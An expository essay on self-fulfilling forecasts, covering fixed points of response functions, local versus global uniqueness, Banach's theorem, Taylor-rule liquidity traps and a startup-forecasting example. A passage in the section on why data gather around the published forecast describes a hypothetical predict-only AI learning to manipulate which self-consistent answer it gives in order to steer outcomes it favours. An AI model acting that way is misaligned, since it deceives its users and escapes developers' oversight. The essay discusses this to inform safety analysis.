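# Self-fulfilling forecasts in predictive AI: why local uniqueness does not prove global uniqueness

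## Forecasts that change their outcomes, and two meanings of "unique"

A published forecast can change the outcome it forecasts. If an energy ministry announces that petrol will probably run short next week, drivers fill their tanks early and petrol stations run out. If a navigation service shows a road as clear, drivers switch to it and it becomes congested. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). The paper's example is a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model rates them as a default risk. The higher rate then makes default more likely.

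The worry is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate since then.

Some forecasts, though, still come true after everyone has read them, and a forecaster who wants to be both public and right has to find one of these. Once one has been found and tested, it is easy to overlook that a very different forecast might also have come true if it had been published instead. Tests near the published forecast can rule out nearby alternatives but not distant ones, and a single curve on a square of graph paper shows why.

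### The response function

Let p be the probability of a petrol shortage that the ministry publishes. The response function f(p) gives the probability of a shortage once drivers have read that forecast. In an invented example, a shortage has a 5 percent chance even if the ministry announces zero risk, and each extra 10 points in the forecast add 5 points to the real risk, so f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p. If the ministry publishes 20 percent, the real risk is 15 percent and the forecast is too high. If it publishes 10 percent, the real risk is also 10 percent. A forecast with f(p) = p is called a fixed point, or a self-consistent forecast. On a graph of f(p) against p, the fixed points lie where the curve meets the diagonal.

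Whether the curve rises or falls depends on how people react. Election polls could have either result, because voters may move towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that researchers disagree about the strength of both effects. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, similarly divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers choosing between two routes.

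This difference affects how many fixed points there can be. If everyone is a hermit, the curve falls all the way across and can meet the rising diagonal only once, so at most one forecast can come true. Trackers make it possible for more than one forecast to come true. In Palacio-Vera's extreme case, everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast completely, so the curve lies along the diagonal and any forecast comes true.

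### What the 1954 theorem established

Two papers from 1954 answered the pessimists. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Both used Brouwer's theorem that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. So if the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast, a correct public forecast exists.

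Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out Simon's version of the proof for a forecast p that is a single number between 0 and 1. Let f(p) be the outcome that follows forecast p. If f is continuous, its graph is an unbroken line from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. In algebra, f(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

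Assuming continuity excludes some realistic cases. Suppose a patient's risk is 60 percent without treatment and 20 percent with it, and doctors treat whenever the published risk is above 50 percent. Any published risk above 50 percent leads to treatment and an actual risk of 20 percent, while any other figure leads to no treatment and an actual risk of 60 percent, so no published risk can be correct. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that thresholds of this kind are common in medicine and education. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit, which concerns the data a forecast draws on. Unless that data belongs to a very narrow class, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

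The 1954 papers also did not give a way to find the forecast. Palacio-Vera observes that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the announcement. Perdomo has since shown that a forecaster who can randomise can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when the response function is discontinuous.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast but doesn't limit how many there can be. The pencil line has to touch the diagonal somewhere, but it can cross it three or five times.

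### Isolated, attracting, globally unique

People call a fixed point "unique" on the strength of quite different findings, and it helps to keep them apart.

The weakest finding is that the fixed point is isolated, or locally unique, meaning that some interval around it contains no other fixed point. This holds if the local slope, the derivative of f at the fixed point, is not 1. The gap f(p) − p is zero at the fixed point and changes there at a rate equal to the slope minus 1. If that rate is not zero, the gap is nonzero at every other p close enough to the fixed point. When a forecaster publishes several linked forecasts, the slope becomes a matrix of derivatives, and the condition is that 1 is not one of its eigenvalues.

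A fixed point is attracting if repeated revision brings nearby forecasts closer to it. Suppose the ministry publishes a forecast, observes how often shortages follow, publishes that frequency as its next forecast, and repeats the process. Near the fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from it by roughly the local slope. If the slope is below 1 in absolute value, forecasts that start near enough converge to the fixed point. With a slope of 0.5, a fixed point of 10 percent and a first forecast of 20 percent, the next forecasts are 15, 12.5 and 11.25 percent, and later ones continue toward 10. The starting forecasts that lead to a given fixed point form its basin of attraction. A local slope below 1 in absolute value guarantees that the basin includes forecasts close to the fixed point, but it doesn't determine how far the basin extends.

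Global uniqueness means that no other fixed point exists anywhere in the set of possible forecasts.

A fixed point can have some of these properties without the others. If the curve falls across the whole range and has a slope of −1.5 where it meets the diagonal, the fixed point is globally unique, but revision never settles there because each correction overshoots by more than the last. In the borderline case, Palacio-Vera's hermits correct all of their last error each period and swing around their only equilibrium forever, though the swings die down if they correct only part of it. The opposite combination, in which a fixed point is isolated and attracting but another lies at the far end of the range, is the dangerous one for a forecaster.

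Isolation and attraction both follow from the derivative of f at 10 percent, which depends only on values of f very close to that point. The ministry can therefore check both by measuring f accurately on any interval around 10 percent, however small. Global uniqueness requires that f(p) differ from p for every forecast p other than 10 percent, so it remains open if any range of forecasts is unexamined.

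### Redrawing the curve where nobody has looked

Suppose the ministry has only published forecasts between 5 and 20 percent, and throughout that range it has found f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p. If the same line continues to 100 percent, 10 percent is the only fixed point.

Suppose the line stays the same up to a forecast of 30 percent, but above that the story leads the evening news and drivers start to queue. The real risk then climbs steadily from 20 percent at a forecast of 30 to 80 percent at a forecast of 60, and stays at 80 for higher forecasts. This curve meets the diagonal at 10, 40 and 80 percent. If the ministry had announced 80 percent, shortages would have followed 80 percent of the time, and its forecasts would have been just as well calibrated as they are at 10. The fixed point at 40 percent is unstable because the slope there is 2, so revision that starts slightly above it rises to 80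 and revision that starts slightly below it falls to 10.

The two curves are identical between 5 and 20 percent, so a larger sample, more precise measurements, or an estimate of the second derivative within that range would not tell them apart.

The same construction works for any continuous response, with any number of linked forecasts, as long as the possible forecasts form a convex set. It uses a forecast q some distance outside the tested region and a smooth weight w(p) between 0 and 1 that equals 0 throughout the tested region and 1 at q. It replaces f(p) with the blend (1 − w(p))·f(p) + w(p)·q. The blend stays in the set of possible outcomes, is as smooth as f, agrees with f throughout the tested region, and has a fixed point at q.

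Real drivers may not change their behavior as sharply as the redrawn curve implies, but nothing in the local tests supports assuming so, because the ministry has no data on how drivers behave at forecasts of 40 or 80 percent. The reaction also need not be that sharp. At the edge of the tested range, a forecast of 20 percent produces a risk of 15 percent. A straight line from there to a fixed point at 80 percent has a slope of about 1.08, so drivers would have to react roughly twice as strongly as they did in the tests. Monetary economists found a real case of this when they added the zero lower bound, the limit below which a central bank cannot cut its nominal interest rate, to policy rules that behaved well near the inflation target.

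### Banach's theorem, and the set it applies to

The figure of 1.08 suggests what kind of assumption would rule out a distant fixed point. Between any two fixed points, the outcome rises by exactly as much as the forecast, so the average slope between them is 1. If the slope stays below 1 over the whole range, there can't be a second fixed point.

Stefan Banach's contraction theorem extends a version of this idea to any number of forecasts. A map is a contraction on a set if there is a number L below 1 such that, for any two forecasts in the set, the resulting outcomes are at most L times as far apart as the forecasts were. The smallest L that works is the map's Lipschitz constant on that set. If the set is closed and the contraction maps it into itself, then the set contains exactly one fixed point, and repeated revision from any starting point in the set converges to it. The set cannot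 contain two fixed points because the map would leave the distance between them unchanged, whereas a contraction must shrink it.

Banach's theorem guarantees a unique fixed point only within the set where its conditions hold. For forecasts from 0 to 30 percent, the redrawn petrol curve has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, and the outcomes fall between 5 and 20 percent, inside the set. The theorem therefore proves that there is exactly one fixed point between 0 and 30 percent. Over the whole range, the same curve has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the theorem does not apply. Reporting "a contraction with constant 0.5" without the range omits the information needed to tell whether the result rules out other fixed points, such as the one at 80 percent.

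A steeply falling curve is not a contraction but still has at most one fixed point, so failing the contraction test does not prove that a curve has more than one.

In performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues assume a limit on how much the data can shift between any two possible models, however far apart. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner combine this limit with conditions on the loss function to apply Banach's theorem to the repeated retraining of a deployed model. The resulting uniqueness is global because the assumption covers the whole set of models. However, Farina and Perdomo call such restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice".

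### Why the data gather around the published forecast

One recurring proposal for making advanced AI safer is to build systems that only predict and never act. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, explains why fixed points matter to this proposal. If people act on the system's answers, an honest answer has to be self-consistent, and the problem with self-consistent answers is "not existence but multiplicity". When several answers would each come true if given, the rule that selects one also selects what happens in the world, and a capable system might learn to manipulate that rule to get outcomes it favours. If the developers could show that only one self-consistent answer exists, they would rule out this kind of manipulation.

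An accuracy record cannot show whether a different forecast would also have come true. The petrol ministry would be perfectly calibrated whether it forecast 10 percent or 80 percent. Perdomo gives a more extreme example, in which a predictor matches the outcomes it induces and passes every calibration test but explains none of the variation in those outcomes. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that developers take on new responsibilities once their predictions steer the world towards some outcomes over others. It seems developers would need to know which other outcomes were available to meet those responsibilities.

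Yet developers mostly have data from forecasts close to the ones they already publish. Farina and Perdomo describe a large platform that might gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. From a day's data, the platform can learn a lot about the response to its current model, but it gets no direct evidence about the response to a model it hasn't released. Successful revisions narrow the evidence further. As the ministry moved its forecast from 20 percent to 15, 12.5 and 11.25, each step covered a smaller part of the curve because the fixed point was attracting.

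Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. To check that a model is stable, a developer collects data under current conditions and confirms that no other model fits those data better. This check is easy, but a model at a distant fixed point would pass it too. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, considered the direct remedy of deploying many different models and recording how the world responds to each. They knew of nobody who had done it. Such a record would cover only the models tried, and collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical. For the ministry, it would mean announcing an 80 percent chance of a petrol shortage to see whether one followed.

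## An interest-rate rule that meets the zero lower bound

In the petrol example, the fixed point at 80 percent existed only because someone redrew the curve to include it. Monetary economists found a case that needed no such change. By the 1990s many of them recommended a simple rule for setting interest rates, and they had checked that it kept inflation steady near a central bank's target. In *The Perils of Taylor Rules* (1999, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2001), Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe pointed out that a central bank can't keep following such a rule once its interest rate reaches zero, and that this gives the economy another fixed point, with lower inflation or even falling prices.

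The forecast here is the public's expectation of inflation. It affects actual inflation because people decide how much to spend and save partly based on how they expect prices to change. We can ask which expectations would come true if everyone held them, even though no ministry publishes this forecast.

### The Fisher equation and active rules

A lender who charges 4 percent while prices rise by 2 percent a year gains about 2 percent in purchasing power. Economists call the 4 percent the nominal interest rate, R, and the 2 percent gain the real interest rate, r. When inflation π is steady and people expect it to stay where it is, the Fisher equation links the three:

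R = r + π.

In the simplest models, r is a constant that reflects how impatient households are. If r is 2 percent, steady inflation of 5 percent goes with a nominal rate of 7 percent, and prices that fall by 1 percent a year go with a nominal rate of 1 percent.

The central bank chooses R. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula that tracked the US Federal Reserve's policy rate closely from 1987 to 1992, apart from a gap around the 1987 stock-market crash. It has an inflation target of 2 percent and a real rate of 2 percent. When output is on trend, it reduces to

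R = 4 + 1.5(π − 2).

So if inflation rises by one point, the bank raises its rate by one and a half points. If the bank raised the rate by less than a point, the real cost of borrowing would fall while inflation was rising. Economists call a rule active where its slope is above 1 and passive where its slope is below 1. Taylor wanted policymakers to use the formula with judgement, but theorists usually model a central bank that follows it exactly. The Philadelphia Fed's *Monetary Policy Benchmarks* (2026) still include Taylor's 1993 rule.

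### Where the trap comes from

Write π* for the inflation target and γ for the slope of the rule. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2009), in *Liquidity traps with global Taylor Rules*, give the simplest version that respects the zero lower bound:

R = max[0, r + π* + γ(π − π*)].

A steady state, the economists' term for this kind of fixed point, must satisfy both the rule and the Fisher equation.

If the nominal rate is above zero, then r + π = r + π* + γ(π − π*), which simplifies to (γ − 1)(π − π*) = 0. Since γ is greater than 1, the only solution is π = π*, the target.

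If the nominal rate is zero, the Fisher equation gives π = −r. This is a solution only if the rule produces a zero rate at that inflation rate. Without the bound, the formula would give (1 − γ)(r + π*), which is negative because γ is above 1 and the normal nominal rate r + π* is positive, so the bound holds the rate at zero.

With Taylor's numbers, one steady state has 2 percent inflation and a 4 percent interest rate, and the other has prices falling by 2 percent a year and an interest rate of zero. At −2 percent inflation, the unbounded formula would give an interest rate of −2 percent, but the bank's rate already reaches zero when inflation falls to about −0.67 percent. Economists call the low-inflation steady state a liquidity trap, because the bank cannot push inflation back up by cutting its rate further.

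Benhabib and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the kink in the formula. It works for any continuous rule that never goes below zero and has a slope above 1 at the target. Just below the target, such a rule gives a lower rate than the Fisher equation does, because it falls more steeply. At π = −r the Fisher equation gives zero, and the rule cannot give less than zero, so the two must meet again either at −r or somewhere between −r and the target. Herbert Simon used the same continuity argument to prove that a correct election forecast exists, and here it proves that there is a second correct forecast.

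A rule with jumps also produces a trap, as long as the bank never raises its rate in response to lower inflation. The paper sets aside as implausible the remaining case, in which the bank suddenly raises its rate while inflation is falling.

This is a worse position than the petrol ministry's. The ministry's tests left the number of fixed points open, whereas an active slope at the target, combined with a floor under the interest rate, rules out uniqueness. The floor need not be exactly zero. Duarte (2016) notes in *How to Escape a Liquidity Trap with Interest Rate Rules* that the true floor can differ from zero, and his results require only that a floor exists. In the example above, a floor of −0.5 percent would move the trap from −2 to −2.5 percent. Central banks still plan around such a floor. The Federal Reserve (2026), for example, says it is prepared to use its full range of tools,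 particularly when its policy rate is stuck at the effective lower bound.

James Bullard, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, thought Japan might already be in the trap. *Seven Faces of "The Peril"* (Bullard 2010) plots monthly inflation and policy rates for the United States and Japan from January 2002 to May 2010, along with the Fisher equation and a curved interest-rate rule. The curve crosses the Fisher line at 2.3 percent inflation and again at −0.5 percent. The American data cluster around the higher crossing and the Japanese data around the lower one, with no overlap between them.

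The picture is weaker evidence than it looks, because any country with a near-zero interest rate and slightly falling prices will sit close to the lower crossing, whatever brought it there. Bullard's other observation, that drawing the rule as a curve or as a straight line makes very little difference near the target, is harder to dispute. The straight line has no lower crossing, so an economist who looks only at American data and draws the straight line will conclude that the economy has only one place to settle.

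### How an economy could slide from the target to the trap

Benhabib and colleagues' main result concerns the paths between the two steady states. They did not think that the existence of two steady states was enough to make active rules dangerous. Inflation usually moves smoothly, so a sudden jump from one to the other isn't convincing.

They start with an economy in which prices adjust instantly and output is constant. Households choose how much to consume and how much money to hold, since money makes spending easier. Let λ be the value to a household of having slightly more to consume. With a dot for the rate of change over time, sensible saving decisions imply

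λ̇ = λ[r + π − R(π)].

When the real return on saving, R − π, is higher than r, households would rather save now and consume later, and λ falls over time.

There is also a direct link between λ and the interest rate. A higher R makes it more costly to hold money, so households hold less of it. The paper assumes that money and consumption are complements, meaning that households value extra consumption less when they hold less money. Since consumption cannot change, λ is then a decreasing function of the interest rate, λ = L(R). Differentiating gives λ̇ = L′(R)R′(π)π̇. Equating this with the saving condition and solving for the change in inflation gives

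π̇ = [−L / (L′R′)] · [R(π) − r − π].

The fraction in front is positive because L′ is negative while L and R′ are positive. Inflation therefore rises when the rule sets a rate above r + π and falls when it sets a rate below it.

The paper's later calculations use the smooth rule R = 6·exp[(π − 4.2)/4], where R and π are in percent and r is 1.8 percent. At the target, inflation is 4.2 percent, the nominal rate is 6 percent and the slope of the rule is 1.5.

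| Inflation | Rate under the rule | r + π | Inflation then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 7.3 | 6.8 | rises |
| 4.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | stays |
| 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | falls |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | falls |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | stays |
| 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | rises |

Inflation moves away from 4.2 percent on both sides and towards 0.7 percent on both sides.

Yesterday's inflation doesn't constrain today's in this economy, so inflation can start at any level, provided that people's expectations from then on turn out to be right and the path can continue forever. A local analysis adds the condition that inflation must stay close to the target of 4.2 percent. Inflation that starts at 4.3 percent rises away from the target, and inflation that starts at 4.1 percent falls away from it. The only equilibrium that meets the added condition is therefore the one that starts exactly at the target.

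The downward paths settle at 0.7 percent. This contradicts an assumption economists had often used to justify the further condition, that any path leaving the neighbourhood would explode and so couldn't happen. Every starting rate between 0.7 and 4.2 percent begins such a downward path, so infinitely many equilibria start arbitrarily close to the target and end in the trap. The economy can follow one of these paths without a shock, because people expect the slide.

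This conclusion assumes that the government adjusts taxes to keep its debt under control whatever happens to prices, which economists call a Ricardian fiscal policy. A government that did not do this could make some of the paths impossible.

Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, argues that economists also have no good reason to exclude inflation paths that start above the target. Households' choices rule out an explosion in real wealth but not in the price level, and hyperinflations have happened. If Cochrane is right, an active rule does not determine a unique inflation rate even in an economy that never gets near the zero lower bound.

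### The calibrated model

Prices in actual economies do not adjust instantly, and most of the research supporting active rules used models in which changing prices is costly. Benhabib and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis in such a model. Each household also runs a firm, sets its own price, and incurs a cost when it changes that price at any rate other than the target inflation rate. Output can now vary, so two numbers, π and λ, describe the state of the economy.

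In the standard version of the model, both eigenvalues of the linearised system at the target have positive real parts, so every nearby path moves away from the target, which makes it locally unique. At the trap, one eigenvalue is positive and the other is negative, so the trap is a saddle, with a single curve along which paths approach it. Benhabib and colleagues traced this curve backwards in time and found that it spirals into the target. An economy can therefore start arbitrarily close to the target, spiral outward, and end up in the trap.

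They proved that when the real rate is low enough and the slope of the rule is only slightly above 1, there are either such paths or paths that end in a permanent cycle around the target. For realistic values, they relied on simulation. They took the 6 percent interest rate and the 4.2 percent inflation rate from US averages since 1960, and the slope of 1.5 from Taylor. With these values, inflation in the trap is 0.7 percent and the rule's slope there is about 0.63.

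By the Fisher equation, the nominal rate in the trap is then 2.5 percent, well above zero. The smooth rule has to keep the rate positive, so it flattens long before it reaches the bound, and the flattening alone produces another steady state. A kinked rule with the same target, real rate and slope would put the trap at −1.8 percent inflation with an interest rate of zero. The two rules are almost indistinguishable near the target. The trap's location, and whether anyone would recognise it as a trap, depend on what the bank would do at inflation rates it may never have experienced.

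The simulations held up well when Benhabib and colleagues changed the other assumptions. The path from target to trap survived each of these changes:

- a rule with a slope of 2 at the target
- an inflation target of 3 percent
- a cost of changing prices one tenth as large, which made the slide much faster
- money that changes hands 20 times a year instead of 3
- a real interest rate of 4 percent
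- a markup of prices over costs of 20 percent instead of 5

Changing the assumptions about money mattered more. When money and consumption were substitutes, some parameter values removed the path, but in most of those cases many equilibrium paths led to the target, so it was no longer locally unique. All of the checks kept the rule's exponential shape, the assumption that determines where the trap lies.

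The paper also warns that the slide could be hard to spot in the data. Along the simulated path, annual inflation stays between 0.7 and 5.7 percent and circles the target for a long time. The rule is active whenever inflation is above 2.6 percent. An econometrician who estimated the rule from these years could well find a slope above 1 and conclude that inflation was fluctuating normally around the target, even though the economy was heading for the trap.

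Forecast errors would not help either, because everyone in the model foresees the path correctly. The petrol ministry could not learn from its accurate record that another fixed point existed, and this econometrician also can't learn that the economy has begun to leave the fixed point it is near.

Bullard did not find the simulated path very believable. Inflation and interest rates swing before suddenly reaching the trap, and people have to foresee the whole sequence. This is a fair objection to the path as a description of how Japan or any other country got into trouble, but the trap exists regardless, because it follows from the rule and the Fisher equation alone.

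### The same economy as a response function

The response function below is an interpretation of the model by Benhabib and colleagues, who do not use one themselves. It assumes the simplest setting, with flexible prices and a constant real rate. For that setting, *Equilibrium Selection, Observability and Backward-stable Solutions* (Evans and McGough, 2018) derives that, apart from shocks, the change in actual inflation equals the change in expected inflation divided by the slope of the interest-rate rule.

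Suppose people start to expect one percentage point less inflation next year. At the current nominal rate, saving now offers a better real return, so they save more and buy less. Weaker demand slows price rises, and the bank responds by cutting its rate. Demand recovers fully once the nominal rate has fallen by one point, because the real return is then back to normal. The bank cuts by 1.5 points for every point that inflation falls, so inflation has to fall by only two thirds of a point to produce that cut. The response function therefore has a slope of 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

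In symbols, actual inflation π must satisfy R(π) = r + πᵉ, where πᵉ is expected inflation. With Taylor's numbers and the kinked rule, this gives

π = 2 + (πᵉ − 2)/1.5

for every expectation above −2 percent. By every test near the target, this response function looks safe. Its slope is 0.67, so the fixed point at 2 percent is isolated and attracting, and the line does not bend anywhere above −2 percent. Someone could choose a range of expectations that starts at −1.99 percent, confirm that the response is a contraction on it, and correctly use Banach's theorem to prove that the range contains exactly one fixed point.

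At an expectation of exactly −2 percent, the nominal rate has to be zero. But the bank sets a zero rate at every inflation rate of −0.67 percent or lower, so all of those inflation rates are consistent with the same expectation, and the graph drops vertically there. One of them is −2 percent, which matches the expectation, so it is a fixed point. For expectations below −2 percent there is no solution, since the nominal rate would have to be negative. The proof on the range above −1.99 percent is still valid, but that range ends one hundredth of a percentage point above the trap at −2 percent.

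The smooth rule has no vertical stretch. Its response function has a slope of about 0.67 at the 4.2 percent target and about 1.6 at the 0.7 percent trap. Each figure is again one over the slope of the rule at that point. These figures leave out the effect of sticky prices on output, so they describe the rule better than they describe the full calibrated model. Like the petrol curve, the response function has a gentle slope at the intended fixed point and a steeper one further away.

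Repeated revision brings most expectations to the target. If people expect 3 percent, they get 3.3 percent. If they then expect 3.3 percent, they get 3.6 percent, and so on towards 4.2. An expectation of 1 percent also rises to the target, although slowly at first. An expectation of 0.5 percent leads to 0.36 percent, then 0.12, then −0.35, moving further from the target each time. The trap is the edge of the target's basin of attraction. We need experiments to find out whether real people revise their expectations in anything like this way.

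### Why economists want paths to leave the target

Under the response function, the target attracts and the trap repels. The roles switch under the equation for the change in inflation. Both descriptions are right, and they come from the same relationship read in opposite directions.

When people foresee inflation correctly, the relationship between one period and the next is R(πₜ) = r + πₜ₊₁. Solve it for today's inflation, and it shows what follows from a given expectation. That is the response function, and its slope at the target is 1/γ. Solve it for next period's inflation instead, and it shows what people must be expecting if today's inflation is to make sense:

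πₜ₊₁ = R(πₜ) − r.

This function has a slope of γ at the target. The two functions are inverses, so wherever one moves inflation closer to a fixed point, the other moves it further away.

Under the kinked rule, if inflation today is 1.9 percent, just under the 2 percent target, equilibrium requires people to expect 1.85 percent next period, 1.775 percent the period after, and lower inflation each period until it reaches −2 percent after ten periods and stays there. If inflation starts at 1.99 percent, it reaches −2 percent after fifteen periods. On each of these paths, all of people's forecasts come true.

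| | Target | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation in the calibrated model | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Slope of the rule | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| Slope of the response function | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| Correctly foreseen paths | leave | approach |
| Repeated revision | approaches | leaves |
| Economists' term | determinate | indeterminate |

Economists call the target determinate when only one starting value of inflation is compatible with staying near it. Inflation can jump to any value today, so this holds if every path but one leaves the neighbourhood. If nearby paths all converged on the target, each of their starting points would be an equilibrium, and the theory would not determine which to expect. In machine learning, the starting point is given, because the model a developer deploys today depends on the one deployed yesterday. Researchers there call a fixed point stable if the next few rounds of retraining would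 bring a nearby model closer to it.

Neither term refers to global uniqueness. Evans and McGough call a linear model determinate when it has exactly one equilibrium that doesn't explode, and that condition covers the whole line. When economists call a linearised version of a nonlinear model determinate, the condition covers only the neighbourhood where the linear approximation is good.

Economists also disagree about which way causation runs. Cochrane quotes Michael Woodford, a leading theorist of interest-rate rules, who held that expectations of future inflation determine inflation today. On that view, a small slip off the target doesn't by itself send the economy further away, because the economy can follow such a path only if people come to expect it. Woodford doubted that they easily would. Cochrane replies that the equations are conditions that hold together and don't specify what causes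 what. A small disturbance can also change expectations a great deal, as when someone sees a waiter trip and expects the plates to crash.

Evans and McGough reach Woodford's view of the order of events by dropping the assumption of perfect foresight. Their households forecast from past data, act on the forecast, see what inflation results, and update. Each expectation then leads to one inflation rate, and with an active rule the process settles at the target. However, they use a linear approximation around the target, which leaves out the trap. Their result helps answer Cochrane's complaint about explosive paths near the target, but it doesn't show what happens to an economy that starts far below it.

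### Removing the bound

If the floor under the interest rate creates the trap, a central bank might try to remove the floor. Suppose it could credibly promise to follow R = r + π* + γ(π − π*) however low inflation went, even if this meant a negative rate. The rule and the Fisher equation would then be two straight lines with different slopes, so they would cross only once, at the target.

In the simplest setting, the zero lower bound rules out paths that start below the target. The path that starts at 1.9 percent would require a negative nominal rate after nine periods. People could then borrow, hold the cash, and make unlimited profits at the government's expense. No equilibrium can include unlimited profits, so the path is impossible from the beginning.

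Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe showed that the remedy can fail in other standard models. They took no position on whether a government could make such a promise believable, and asked only what would follow if it did. They returned to the economy in which money and consumption are complements, now with an active rule at every inflation rate. For a common form of preferences (Cobb-Douglas, with b the weight on money), the nominal rate changes according to

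Ṙ = [(1 − 1/γ)/b] · R · (R − R*),

where R* = r + π* is the rate at the target. If R starts anywhere between zero and R*, the last factor is negative and R falls. But the change is also proportional to R itself, so the fall slows down as R gets small. The rate gets ever closer to zero and never reaches it. The bank never has to carry out its promise of a negative rate, and so the promise doesn't exclude these paths. There is one for every starting rate between zero and R*, and many of those start right next to the target.

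The point these paths approach is not a steady state, because households would want to hold an infinite amount of money at a nominal rate of exactly zero. With Taylor's numbers, inflation approaches −0.67 percent and the nominal rate approaches zero, so the real return approaches 0.67 percent, below the 2 percent that a steady state requires. Households accept the lower return because their real money holdings keep growing, which makes consumption increasingly valuable to them. Since those holdings never stop growing, even an exhaustive search for steady states cannot find this outcome.

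The result holds in both discrete and continuous time, but it depends on particular assumptions about money. If the satisfaction people get from consumption does not depend on how much money they hold, the value of consumption stays constant, the Fisher equation holds at every moment, and the target is the only possibility. The paths can also disappear if people come to hold all the money they could use. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe give an example in which some goods require cash, others can be bought on credit, and the demand for money stops growing as the interest rate approaches zero. Liquidity traps return in that economy when the rule includes the zero lower bound.

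For sticky prices, they relied on a single worked example with the same 6 percent interest rate, 4.2 percent target and slope of 1.5 as before. The nominal rate again approaches zero, but people end up spending almost all their time working because their growing money holdings make extra income so attractive. Real liquidity traps don't look like that, so the example is better taken as proof that such paths are possible than as a description of a real trap. Other kinds of commitment can rule out these paths, including a promise to run large enough government deficits whenever inflation falls too low.

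The number of self-consistent forecasts therefore depends on what counts as a forecast. If a forecast must be a single inflation rate that holds forever, the economy without a bound has only one, the target. If a forecast can give a different rate for each future date, then under Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe's assumptions infinitely many forecasts would come true once everyone believed them, and only one of them is constant.

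## One published probability with several self-consistent values

An inflation forecast can in principle be any number, but a published probability and the real probability that follows it must both lie between 0 and 1. This limits how many fixed points there can be, but there can still be more than one.

Heitzig gives an example with three self-consistent values. A founder asks an AI system how likely a startup is to succeed, and the investors read the answer too. A high estimate brings in money and makes everyone work harder, while a low one does the opposite. If the system announces 10, 80 or 90 percent, the real chance of success becomes the number announced.

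### The startup curve

Heitzig also gives a formula for the response. Slightly rearranged, it is

f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

Between 0 and 1, the product after the first minus sign is zero only when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so those are the only fixed points. The curve rises throughout, from 5 percent at a forecast of zero to 95 percent at a forecast of 100 percent. Heitzig chose the formula to fit the story, so it illustrates a possibility and doesn't estimate how real investors behave.

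The local slopes are about 0.49 at 10 percent, 1.17 at 80 percent, and 0.79 at 90 percent. Repeated revision therefore moves nearby forecasts toward 10 or 90 percent and away from 80 percent. The table shows how two initial forecasts, in percent, change with each revision.

| Revisions | First forecast 85 | First forecast 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 72.5 |
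| 5 | 87.2 | 65.2 |
| 10 | 88.8 | 30.7 |
| 15 | 89.6 | 10.9 |

The first forecasts are only 10 points apart, but one sequence ends at 90 percent and the other at 10 percent. The fixed point at 80 percent separates the two basins of attraction. Heitzig also assumes that the startup would have a 40 percent chance if the system declined to answer. A sequence that starts from that neutral figure also ends at 10 percent.

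Suppose the developers intend the forecast to be 90 percent and test announcements between 87 and 93 percent. They measure response slopes between 0.63 and 0.93, and the outcomes fall between 87.4 and 92.1 percent. The response is therefore a contraction on the tested range and maps that range into itself, so the range contains exactly one fixed point. The next fixed point is at 80 percent, 7 points below the lowest forecast they tested.

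Testing slightly lower forecasts might not have helped much, because the curve is never more than half a point above the diagonal between 80 and 90 percent. The developers would need more than 20,000 comparable startups to distinguish a success rate of 85.5 percent from the announced 85 with ordinary statistical confidence. With a few hundred, every forecast from 80 to 90 would look correct, and the developers would have little warning that revising a forecast just below 80 would lower it.

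### Flat responses pass most easily

Most real responses can't keep rising at the same rate. Once nearly every willing investor has put money in, an even more confident forecast has nobody left to persuade. Modellers often describe this flattening with the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1/4. Consider the response

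f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9·s(12(p − 0.5)).

The fixed points are about 0.054, 0.5 and 0.946. The slope is about 0.05 at both outer fixed points and 2.7 at the middle one.

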